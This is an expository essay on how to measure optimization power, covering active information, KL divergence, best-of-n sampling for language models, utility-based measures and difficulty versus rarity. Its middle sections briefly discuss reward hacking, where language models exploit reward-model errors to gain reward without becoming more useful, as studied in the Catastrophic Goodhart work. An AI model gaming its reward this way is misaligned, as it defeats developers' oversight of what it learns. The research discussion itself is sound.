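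The uniform assumption usually doesn't fit real problems, where similar candidates tend to have similar values. This similarity is why a search that makes small changes and keeps the improvements often works. Someone who holds the uniform assumption also can't learn this pattern from evidence. In Häggström's thought experiment, we test 1,000 pairs of neighboring candidates and find that the two values in each pair are almost the same, while different pairs have very different values. Anyone would expect the next pair to match too, but under the uniform assumption, these results don't change the probability that it will.

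*How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?*, also by Häggström, similarly points out that if every possible image is equally likely, an image is almost certain to look plain grey. That assumption gives absurd scores to ordinary events. Someone who wants an all-black picture and takes a photograph with the lens cap on would score a million bits if the picture has a million pixels, each black or white.

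The arithmetic of active information is still correct, and the 5 bits for the lock do describe an advantage over random guessing. The criticism applies to assuming that random guessing is what would otherwise have happened, and therefore that somebody had to supply every bit above it. Dembski and Marks themselves note that "Other baselines can be used."

*The Famine of Forte* (2016), a later paper on active information, keeps the uniform comparison and proves that at most a fraction 2^-b of possible search strategies have b or more bits of active information. At most one strategy in 1,024 therefore reaches 10 bits. This fraction gives every strategy equal weight, so it describes someone who picks a strategy at random. It doesn't describe someone who picks hill climbing because neighboring candidates resemble each other.

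Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, instead start from a null distribution p₀, which describes the outcomes with no tuning. They model a tuned search by shifting probability toward outcomes with a high value f(x):

$$p_\theta(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{\theta f(x)}$$

When θ is 0, the search follows the null distribution, and larger values of θ favor good outcomes more strongly. Active information can also be estimated from repeated runs. For example, if a search reaches its target in 80 of 100 runs and the null probability is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is log2 800, or about 9.6 bits. The runs provide only the 80% success rate, so the null probability has to come from another source.

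### Language models with an explicit baseline

In work on language models, the baseline is often a *reference model*, which gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers adjust this model to get responses with a higher reward, usually as scored by a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes the usual objective, which is to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The distribution that maximizes this objective has the same form as Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer's formula, with the reference model as p₀ and the reward as f.

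The penalty is the KL divergence of the adjusted model π from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log_2 \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If we sample from the reference model until a response falls in a success set with probability 1/1,024, the KL divergence is exactly 10 bits. This matches the set's optimization power. Any other method that always lands in the set has a KL divergence of at least 10 bits. KL divergence has no preference ordering of its own, though, so a change that makes responses worse can have as many bits as one that makes them better. (Scott Garrabrant's KL-based measure of optimization adds preferences.)

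Developers want as much reward as possible from few of these bits, because a model with a small KL divergence from the reference model probably keeps most of its abilities.

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simple way to increase reward without changing the model. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. To calculate its KL divergence, let u be the share of the reference model's responses with a reward no higher than the chosen one's. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence in natural units (*nats*) is therefore

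$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, giving log2 n − 1.44(n − 1)/n.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | Average optimization power (bits) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 2.16 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4.88 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 10.80 | 99.9% |

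The two columns in bits differ because KL divergence compares whole distributions, while optimization power scores each response by its rank. A single draw involves no selection, so its KL divergence is zero, but its average optimization power is above zero. This feature of the original measure bothered Altair. The last column shows how often the chosen response can beat an ordinary one from the reference model. That rate has little room to rise after 16 draws, although both measures in bits keep growing.

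Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is generally only an upper bound. It is exact if there are no tied rewards and no single response has a positive probability, as with a continuous range of outcomes. Real models have a finite list of responses, so the true value is lower for two or more draws. The difference is tiny if the draws are very unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats for n draws. With δ at one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats for 16 draws. For 1,000 draws, the limit on the error is about 2 nats, which is too loose to be much use.

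The formula greatly overestimates the KL divergence for short answers. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and "yes" has the higher reward. The KL divergence can't exceed 1 bit however many draws we take, because even always answering "yes" diverges from the reference model by only 1 bit. But the formula gives 8.5 bits for 1,000 draws. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that also uses the probability of the chosen response, and it stays close to the true value in this example.

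### Relabelling and merging responses

KL divergence avoids some of the problems with encodings. If we replace every response with a unique code number, each model's probability for a response becomes its probability for that response's number, so every ratio in the formula stays the same. A one-to-one change of coordinates also preserves the ratios, as with Jaynes's reference density.

Merging responses can lower KL divergence but never raise it. Suppose the reference model answers "Yes" a quarter of the time, "Yes, it is" a quarter of the time and "No" half the time. An adjusted model says "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. The KL divergence is 0.5 bits. If we merge the two ways of saying yes, both models say yes half the time, and the KL divergence drops to 0 because the adjustment changed only the wording. The KL divergence stays the same when the adjustment multiplied the probabilities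 of the merged responses by the same factor.

This property, the *data processing inequality*, also explains why the best-of-n formula is an upper bound. The formula is exact when ranking by a continuous u, but real responses merge ranges of u into single outcomes. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses this approach to bound other measures of distance. For example, swapping the two models in the KL formula changes the bound to n − 1 − ln n nats. For 16 draws, that is 17.6 bits instead of 2.65, because the swapped version gives much more weight to the poor responses that selection nearly eliminates. Even with an explicit baseline, we still have to choose how to measure the distance from it.

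### What the bits select for

Best-of-n is still widely used. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that it achieves very competitive win rates for a given KL budget, but also that recent research has questioned whether KL divergence is the right penalty.

The reward model can be wrong. Selecting the best of 16 responses counts as at most 2.65 bits of optimization, whether the responses it favors are better or merely exploit its mistakes (*reward hacking*). Earlier theoretical work had found best-of-n suboptimal when the goal is a high average of the true reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that it is optimal for achieving a high win rate, given a suitable number of draws and mild conditions on the reference and reward models. Best-of-n can therefore look optimal or suboptimal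 with the same reference model, depending on whether we judge the results by win rate or average true reward.

The reference model is also a choice. It is closer to the ordinary cleaner than to a robot moving at random, since it already writes fluent sentences and that fluency isn't counted as optimization here. If developers adjust a model before applying best-of-n, the 2.65 bits for 16 draws measure the distance from the adjusted model. Adding them to the KL divergence of the first step doesn't give the distance from the original model. For example, if the selection exactly undid the adjustment, both steps would have a positive KL divergence, but the final distribution of responses would be 0 bits from the original.

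## Measures that use how much better an outcome is

A measure based only on the ranking of outcomes does not depend on how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that the first case should count as more optimization. That would require a measure based on utilities, which specify how much an agent values each outcome.

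Armstrong showed that average scores are a poor guide to gambles, and the worse of two options can have the higher average score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always reaches 3 scores 0.58 bits. An agent with an even chance of 0 or 4 has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, 0.79 bits. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel give this example in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), where they look for a measure based on utilities.

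### Utilities have no natural unit or zero

Utilities are usually based on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, the agent acts as if it assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and maximizes the expected value. The theorem does not fix the unit or the zero point of these utilities, which is why Yudkowsky avoided average utility when comparing minds. A score that changes when we rescale or shift the utilities depends partly on our arbitrary choice of unit or zero point.

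In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair tentatively divided the rate of increase in expected utility by the absolute value of its current level, so that a constant score would mean exponential growth. This score depends on where zero is set. A step from 1 to 2 scores 1, but if we add 100 to every utility, the same step goes from 101 to 102 and scores about 0.01. Altair argued that utility has a natural zero, the point at which an agent has no resources and can't do anything. A commenter replied that this confuses the value of a situation with the resources for improving it.

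John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) converts utilities into bits. It gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility, and uses a code with shorter descriptions for more probable outcomes. Raising expected utility by 1 then shortens the average description by 1 bit, but doubling all the utilities doubles the saving. Wentworth noted this free scale factor. It doesn't affect his main aim of reinterpreting utility maximization, but it makes the number of bits arbitrary as a score.

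### Six requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out what a good measure should do. Their own measure depends on the baseline distribution of outcomes, the distribution once the agent acts, and the agent's utilities.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Continuity | The score never jumps when probabilities or utilities change slightly |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing |
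| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An agent that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores 0 |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score |
| Convex-linearity | A gamble's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores |

They also had an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure that merely restates expected utility isn't interesting in this sense.

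Unfortunately, the six formal requirements allow only measures of this form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{expected utility with the agent} - \text{baseline expected utility}}{c}$$

The scale factor c is positive and can depend on the baseline and the utilities. It has to double when all the utilities double, and stay the same when the same constant is added to all of them.

For example, suppose the baseline makes utilities of 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, so baseline expected utility is 1. Always reaching a utility of 1 leaves expected utility unchanged, so a utility of 1 must score 0. An even chance of 0 or 2 also leaves it unchanged, so by convex-linearity the scores of those two outcomes must cancel. The three outcomes score −k, 0 and k, evenly spaced like their utilities, and only k is left to choose. Ranking the outcomes instead gives scores of 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits.

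The general proof works the same way. Convex-linearity makes the score an average of one number per outcome, and strict monotonicity makes those averages rank gambles as expected utility does. Two sets of numbers that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their unit and zero, by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and the fourth requirement fixes the zero.

Plenty of measures meet all six requirements, even though the post calls its finding an impossibility result. These measures tend to fail the seventh. Strictly, they meet all six only if we exclude agents that value all outcomes equally. Shrinking every utility toward zero can't change the score, but the score must be 0 once the utilities are all equal, so it jumps at that point. The result also leaves open whether some clever choice of c would be interesting, though MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel describe it as "moderately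 strong evidence" that none is.

Another option is to drop a requirement. One commenter questioned the fourth and fifth using the example of a person who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. Under these requirements, the job must score higher if it pays more, even though the robbery may be harder to pull off. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The six requirements assume that we want to measure useful optimization rather than difficulty.

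### Adding an outcome that never occurs

A score shouldn't change when we add an outcome that has zero probability with or without the agent. Optimization power meets this condition if it uses a baseline distribution, but several utility-based measures don't.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. To avoid depending on an arbitrary zero, it measures every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

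$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{success set}} p(x)\,(u(x)-u(w))}{\sum_{\text{all } x} p(x)\,(u(x)-u(w))}$$

If utilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely and the agent reaches 2, the share is 2/(0 + 1 + 2), or 2/3, and the score is 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 changes the score, because the other three utilities are now measured from −1,000 and become 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002. The share falls to 1,002/3,003 and the score rises to 1.58 bits.

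The post states the opposite, that such an addition can make the score "arbitrarily low". It argues that nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, so the agent gets no credit. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. The outcomes that rank below the achieved one also avoid the worst outcome, so they add to the denominator without adding to the numerator. As the impossible outcome gets worse, each remaining outcome's share approaches its probability, and the score rises toward ordinary optimization power. *Optimisation Measures* repeats the error. The measure is still fragile, since adding an impossible outcome nearly tripled the score.

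More seriously, the worst possible outcome adds nothing to the total, so the second best of three outcomes always scores 0, however close it is to the best. This example motivated the measure. If the best outcome is worth 1,000 instead of 2, reaching it scores only about 0.001 bits, because that outcome already accounted for nearly all of the baseline's expected utility.

A simpler measure divides the gain in expected utility by the range of utilities, from worst to best. It fits the form that the six requirements allow. In the original example, the gain is 1 and the range is 2, so the score is 0.5. Adding the impossible outcome, with utility −1,000, increases the range to 1,002 and reduces the score to about 0.001.

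A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested abandoning bits and offered two other divisors: the largest possible gain over the baseline, and the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which is how far utilities typically fall from their average. The table shows what happens to each measure when the agent always reaches 2.

| Measure | Original three outcomes | Impossible outcome at −1,000 | Impossible outcome at 1,001 |
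|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Share of baseline utility | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Gain divided by range | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gain divided by largest possible gain | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Gain divided by standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The standard deviation passes because it weights each outcome by its baseline probability. It is the best of these fixes, but an extreme outcome can still change the score even if it is very unlikely. If the outcome at −1,000 has a baseline probability of one in a million, the score falls from 1.22 to 0.77, while optimization power hardly changes.

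Philosophers face a similar choice when they are unsure which moral theory is right and want to weigh several against each other. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) found that scaling by range has the advantage that duplicating an option doesn't change the range, whereas it does change the standard deviation if every option has equal weight. A commenter objected that the range lets remote possibilities determine what we do. Armstrong replied that his range covers only the expected utilities of policies the agent could follow. This excludes impossible outcomes, but not absurd policies that nobody would choose.

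Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively favor equalizing the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. This requires a weight for every possible option, which they take from the decision-maker's prior beliefs. Duplicating an option then doesn't change the variance, as long as the copies split the original's weight. But the variance does depend on the weights, just as optimization power depends on the baseline.

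### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping convex-linearity. His measure starts from the idea of "disturbance", how far an action moves the world from its baseline, whether for better or worse. An agent's score is the least disturbance that would produce at least as much expected utility as the agent did. An agent that turns everything upside down for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough. With KL divergence as the disturbance, the score is

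$$\min_{p'} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') \quad \text{such that } p' \text{ has at least the achieved expected utility}$$

Here p is the baseline and p' ranges over all alternative distributions.

Suppose again that utilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and that an agent raises expected utility from 1 to 1.5. Let a be the probability of 0 in the alternative distribution. The probabilities must add up to 1 and give an average of 1.5, so the probability of 2 is a + 1/2 and the probability of 1 is 1/2 − 2a. The KL divergence is then

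$$-\frac{1}{3}\log_2\left[27\,a\left(\tfrac12 - 2a\right)\left(a + \tfrac12\right)\right]$$

This is smallest when the product in the brackets is largest. Setting its derivative to zero gives 6a² + a − 1/4 = 0, so a is about 0.137. The three probabilities are 0.137, 0.226 and 0.637, and the score is 0.30 bits.

Now add an outcome with a utility of 1,001 and zero baseline probability. Move a small probability ε to it, shrinking the other three by the same factor, 1 − ε. Expected utility becomes

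$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 + 1001\,\varepsilon = 1 + 1000\,\varepsilon$$

so ε = 0.0005 is enough to reach 1.5. KL divergence weights each outcome by its baseline probability, so the new outcome adds nothing to the sum. Each of the other three contributes a third of log2(1/(1 − ε)), for a total of about 0.0007 bits. The agent's score therefore drops from 0.30 bits to at most 0.0007, although its behavior is the same and the new outcome never occurs. With a still higher utility, the score can get as close to zero as we like. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had criticized the earlier measure for this kind of brittleness, but they judged Garrabrant's "not obviously weird".

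The proposal has two other odd features. An agent that always reaches 2 scores infinitely many bits, because p' would have to rule out outcomes that the baseline allows. And because the proposal drops convex-linearity, an agent that raises expected utility to 1.5 but acts only half the time, leaving the baseline unchanged otherwise, scores 0.07 bits instead of half of the 0.30 bits it would score by always acting.

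For losses, *Optimisation Measures* uses a negative score whose size is the least disturbance needed to bring the agent's distribution back to the baseline's expected utility. It states that the combined measure satisfies strict monotonicity, but this is true only for gains. With the same three outcomes, an agent with an even chance of 0 or 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 and scores −0.5 bits. An agent with an 80% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of 2 has a lower expected utility, 0.4, but a higher score, −0.28 bits. The second agent needs less disturbance to return to the baseline's expected utility because it can shift probability to an outcome it already reaches.

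### Swapping the two distributions

Reversing the KL divergence to weight outcomes by their probability in p' instead of p would stop impossible outcomes from mattering. The agent that reaches 1.5 would score 0.28 bits with or without the outcome at 1,001. But any probability on an outcome that has zero probability under the baseline would make the divergence infinite.

The reversed version has its own drawback, since it can be infinite. Suppose a room never gets tidy without a robot, and the robot tidies it 99% of the time. Garrabrant's version gives the robot 6.6 bits, but the reversed version gives it infinitely many.

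The reversal also doesn't help when a huge prize is merely very unlikely. If the outcome at 1,001 has a baseline probability of one in a million, the agent's score drops from 0.28 bits to less than 0.004. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the baseline is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, we can find a distribution with an average as high as we like and a reversed KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

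For example, suppose the chance of a utility above x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so the chance of a utility above a million is one in a trillion. Raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to expected utility, with a KL divergence from the baseline of only about 0.0002 bits. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 14 bits. Under the first baseline, the reversed measure would give every achievement a score of essentially zero. Kwa and colleagues also proved that with a light-tailed baseline, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain.

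They were studying language models whose developers limit KL divergence from a reference model to prevent reward hacking. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get enormous reward this way without becoming any more useful. The rewards in their experiments mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for responses with extreme rewards and calculated that producing the best one 1% of the time would take about 19 bits and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

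### Scoring decisions instead of outcomes

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The predictions come from a family of models that range from random to perfectly competent, and the score uses the model that fits best. Multiplying the utilities by 2 doesn't change the score, because a model with a different level of competence then makes the same predictions.

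In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. Adding an outcome that no decision can bring about makes no difference. (A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure counts working against a goal as equally goal-directed.)

Adding decisions or options does raise the maximum score, however, because the maximum is the base-two logarithm of the number of options, summed over all the decisions. Suppose we also count standing still and digging as options. Neither gets the cheese, and the mouse never does either, but the 80% mouse now scores 0.96 bits for the same behavior. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a larger problem gives more opportunity to see it. That is reasonable,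 but someone still has to decide what counts as an option.

### Keeping only the ranking

Altair later came to think that searching for a utility-based measure was a mistake. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, he insists that the criterion is "emphatically not a utility function". He uses "optimization" to mean only that a system moves up an ordering over time, like the probe rolling into its crater. Only agents need utilities, because they have to choose actions without knowing exactly what will follow.

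Using only a ranking of outcomes addresses the failures above quite well. A ranking has no unit or zero to choose, and an outcome with zero baseline probability can't distort the score, however good or bad it is. But as Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* points out, a ranking can show that two systems are both moving toward better outcomes, while comparing how strongly they do so usually requires something more, such as a probability distribution or a utility function.

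Altair's own example shows that a ranking of outcomes can leave out information needed to compare actions. Suppose the states A, B, C, D and E run from worst to best. One action has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the utilities are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. Making E slightly better or worse would make the second action better or worse than the first, without changing the ranking of the states.

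*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares an agent that is equally likely to reach the best or third-best state with one that reaches either the second-best or fourth-best. If the second agent's chances are also even, the ranking alone is enough to show that the first agent is better. But if the second agent has a 90% chance of reaching the second-best state, the answer depends on how much better each state is than the next. The same problem arises over time, because we can't average ranks to compare an agent that performs steadily with one that briefly does very well. Altair deals with this problem over time by judging only the final state.

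We could average the bits instead. If A to E are equally likely in the baseline, the action that risks A for a chance of E scores 1.39 bits, and the other scores 1.02. But this treats bits as utilities, so moving from D to E counts for about three times as much as moving from A to B, regardless of how much the agent values each change. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that measuring agents in uncertain environments turns into maximizing a numerical reward anyway, which casts doubt on the purely ordinal approach. This objection is strong for agents that gamble but much weaker for a probe in a crater.

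## Rare outcomes that are easy to reach

Even when everyone agrees on the possible outcomes, their ranking and their baseline probabilities, the score in bits measures only how rare success would be under random choice. Some extremely rare outcomes are easy to reach, so the score doesn't measure *difficulty*, which is the number of trials or the amount of time, computation or human effort that a solver needs.

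In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the philosopher Toby Ord described two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success has a probability of 2 in 2^10,000,000 and scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less. If a tenth of the bits could vary freely without spoiling the song, it would score at most 9 million bits. Yet the first task is much easier, because a few lines of code can produce a constant string.

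Shane Legg had made the general point six weeks earlier, in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. For example, finding a 128-bit encryption key scores only 128 bits, but someone who learns only whether each guess works would need more than 10^38 guesses on average. Legg particularly objected to Yudkowsky's description of the measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", because a very simple program on modest hardware can get an enormous score.

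### Equal odds, unequal work

Ord's tasks differ in rarity as well as difficulty. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion with Stuart Armstrong, a commenter suggested two tasks that can have exactly the same rarity. The first is to find the y that makes x + y = z when x and z are known, which only takes subtraction. The second is the *Boolean satisfiability* problem, or SAT, which is to find which variables in a logical formula have to be true and which false for the whole formula to be true.

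Suppose the task is to find the y that solves x + y = z, where the numbers have 100 binary digits. Only one of the 2^100 possible values of y is right. If a logical formula has 100 true-or-false variables and only one combination satisfies it, the odds are the same, so both answers score 100 bits. Subtraction finds y in a single pass over the digits, but no known method is fast on every formula, and testing all 2^100 combinations at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

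The example shows that equal scores on different tasks don't imply equal ability. But it doesn't quite support the commenter's conclusion that the measure rates bc, a basic calculator program, as highly as a machine that could instantly solve SAT and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The calculator would fail at SAT, so their scores would differ if both were tested on both tasks.

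SAT formulas also vary a lot in difficulty. Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023) explains that NP-hardness, the technical sense in which SAT is hard, concerns the worst case and not the cases people encounter. A formula that states whether each of 100 variables is true has only one solution among 2^100 possible assignments, but anyone can read that solution off the formula.

### A hill and a mountain range

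A commenter named David compared two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and the other with many peaks. The aim in both is to reach the highest point. Suppose each landscape is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with one highest cell, so that reaching it scores 19.9 bits. On a smooth hill, a walker that always steps to the highest neighboring cell gets there in at most 999 steps. In the landscape with many peaks, the same walker stops at the first peak it climbs. If there are 100 peaks and the walker is equally likely to end up on any of them, it reaches the highest once in 100 climbs on average.

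David suggested judging an optimizer by its average score over a class of landscapes. Suppose 500 cells are at least as high as the lesser peak where the walker usually stops, so stopping there scores 11 bits. If half the landscapes are hills and half are ranges, the walker averages 15.5 bits, compared with 19.9 for a climber that always finds the top. The average shows a difference that a test on hills alone would miss. But if only 1% of landscapes are ranges, the gap between them shrinks from 4.4 bits to 0.09, so someone still has to decide how common each kind is.

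In a comment on *Optimization*, Andy_the_Programmer proposed converting the hard space into the terms of the easy one before comparing them. Legg replied that this is always possible, because we can list all the points from best to worst and pick the first. But making that list requires solving the problem first.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that some spaces are easier to search than others, but he thought this was a matter of effort, which depends on the searcher. Natural selection changes strands of DNA, and a human engineer changes a design, so one can get stuck where the other succeeds immediately. He also noted that a recent program played checkers perfectly. If a mechanical solution meant a task needed no optimization, playing checkers would need none, which he found absurd.

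The checkers example counts against the claim that easy tasks involve no optimization, but it doesn't refute Legg and David's weaker claim that the same number of bits can require very different abilities.

Yudkowsky replied to Ord that a solver might not understand the task. If it can only submit strings to a black box that reports success or failure, the constant string is harder to find than a song, because fewer strings succeed. He concluded that people who call the constant string easier can't be talking about the raw difficulty of optimization.

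Another commenter objected that restricting the feedback to pass or fail changes the problem. If the box graded each attempt from bad to good and the solver could learn from the grades, the constant string would still be much easier than the song.

An example supports the objection. Suppose the box reports how many pairs of neighboring bits differ. The solver can flip every bit from some position onward, which changes whether the bits match in only one pair, and keep the change if the number falls. It needs one trial to start and one more for each pair.

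| What the solver has | Trials for 20 bits | Trials for 10 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | About 524,000 on average | About 2^9,999,999 on average |
| Number of mismatched pairs | At most 20 | At most 10 million |
| An understanding of the task | 1 | 1 |

Success gets a score of 19 bits for the short string and 9,999,999 bits for the long one, whichever row applies. Grades would probably help much less with the song, since almost every random file would get the lowest grade. Even with useful grades, a solver can fail if it lacks the right moves. A solver that flips one bit at a time and keeps only improvements gets stuck at 000111, because no single flip reduces the number of mismatched pairs.

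Rarity is a good guide to difficulty when a solver learns only whether each candidate passes or fails. It would also be one if knowing the value of one candidate didn't help predict the value of any other. The "no free lunch" result that Wolpert and Macready proved in *The Mathematics of Search* describes that second situation, and Legg said that only a strong believer in it could deny his point. In real problems, as Häggström argued against Dembski, the value of one candidate usually does help predict the values of others.

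Yudkowsky proposed a separate concept, "impressiveness", for the ordinary sense in which a solution is clever or hard to find, which we would define in terms of optimization power. One version gives more weight to the places a searcher would look first. If you lose your keys and half of the weight is on your coat pocket, finding them there scores 1 bit. Someone who understands Ord's first task puts nearly all the weight on the two correct strings, so producing one of them scores almost nothing. This fits our intuitions, but the score for an outcome then depends on who is searching.

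Yudkowsky warned against mixing the two concepts. He thought we should compare Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue, with the machine and not with its programmers, because Kasparov and the machine both had to find good moves in every game.

### How rare is a good search algorithm?

Yudkowsky also suggested measuring ease one level up, by asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. The Python program `print('0'*10**7)` prints the constant string of 10 million zeros and has only 16 characters. At 8 bits per character, the string's score one level up is at most 128 bits instead of 9,999,999. If the shortest program for a pleasant MP3 needs 10,000 characters, the song scores about 80,000 bits and now ranks above the string, which matches Ord's intuition.

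This result depends on giving short programs more weight. If every search strategy has equal weight, the limit from *The Famine of Forte* applies. A strategy that always produces a constant string has 9,999,999 bits of active information, so at most one strategy in 2^9,999,999 is that good. Scoring the choice of strategy instead of the string therefore doesn't lower the score. Dembski and Marks called the problem of choosing a strategy a "search for a search", and *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* credits them with proving how hard it is to find a good algorithm for a fixed problem.

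So we still have to specify a space and its weights, but the space now consists of programs. The result also depends on the programming language. If a language had a built-in command `song()`, the song would need only six characters, or 48 bits, and would again look easier than the constant string. Yudkowsky anticipated this in his reply to Ord, where he asked Ord to imagine a mind that finds it very easy to sing MP3s.

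Moving up a level does take into account whether a problem's structure suits the program, though, which a count of outcomes doesn't measure. English (2000) showed that a search program can't reduce the complexity of a particular problem by more than the program's own complexity. Almost all possible problems are highly random and have little structure to exploit, so a short program can do well only if the problem has structure that suits it. The constant string would probably be simpler than the song in any two ordinary programming languages, but which of two songs is simpler might depend on the language.

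One version of Kosoy's measure separates subtraction from SAT by including running time as well as program length. Program length alone doesn't separate them, because a program that solves SAT by trying every combination is also short. Subtracting 100-digit binary numbers takes perhaps 300 steps, which adds about 8 bits, while trying up to 2^100 combinations can add 100 bits or more.

### Exhaustive search and deadlines

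Tim Tyler objected in response to *Optimization* that exhaustive search, which tries everything and keeps the best result, usually scores highest on a measure that ignores trials, time and other resources. He repeated the objection in 2012, complaining that a "brain-dead algorithm" got the top score.

Armstrong replied that the measure is based on the outcome a system actually achieves, so resources already count indirectly. If someone will smash an AI unless it produces something within a year, and it is still searching when the year ends, it scores zero. Tyler pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it. Armstrong accepted this because he thought the score applied to a whole system, including its code, hardware and available power, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

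Suppose a machine tests a billion random candidates per second from a vast space and can report the best one so far at any time. Its score averages about 40 bits after ten minutes, 56 after a year and 59 after ten years. Armstrong's score of zero therefore applies only to a search that reports nothing until it finishes. Exhaustive search still doesn't get the maximum score in a large space with a deadline, because each additional bit doubles the search time.

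Tyler conceded that this objection was "largely ineffectual", but still thought "optimization power" was a misleading name for a score on a single problem. Armstrong's answer also makes the score depend on the surroundings. He was willing to say that Legg's simple algorithm has immense optimization power, but added that the power would drop close to zero if competent opponents tried to stop it.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has a more serious problem with time because it ignores the computation an agent needs, as Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. AIXI scores highest on this measure, but a real agent built like it would compute forever without acting.

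### Dividing by resources

If the score measures a whole system, a faster computer can raise it with the same algorithm. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. In the comments on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, Richard Kennaway asked whether the measure should be in bits per second. He then noted that such a measure would be proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

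Yudkowsky admitted in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that division was a very naive method. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspected the second was better designed.

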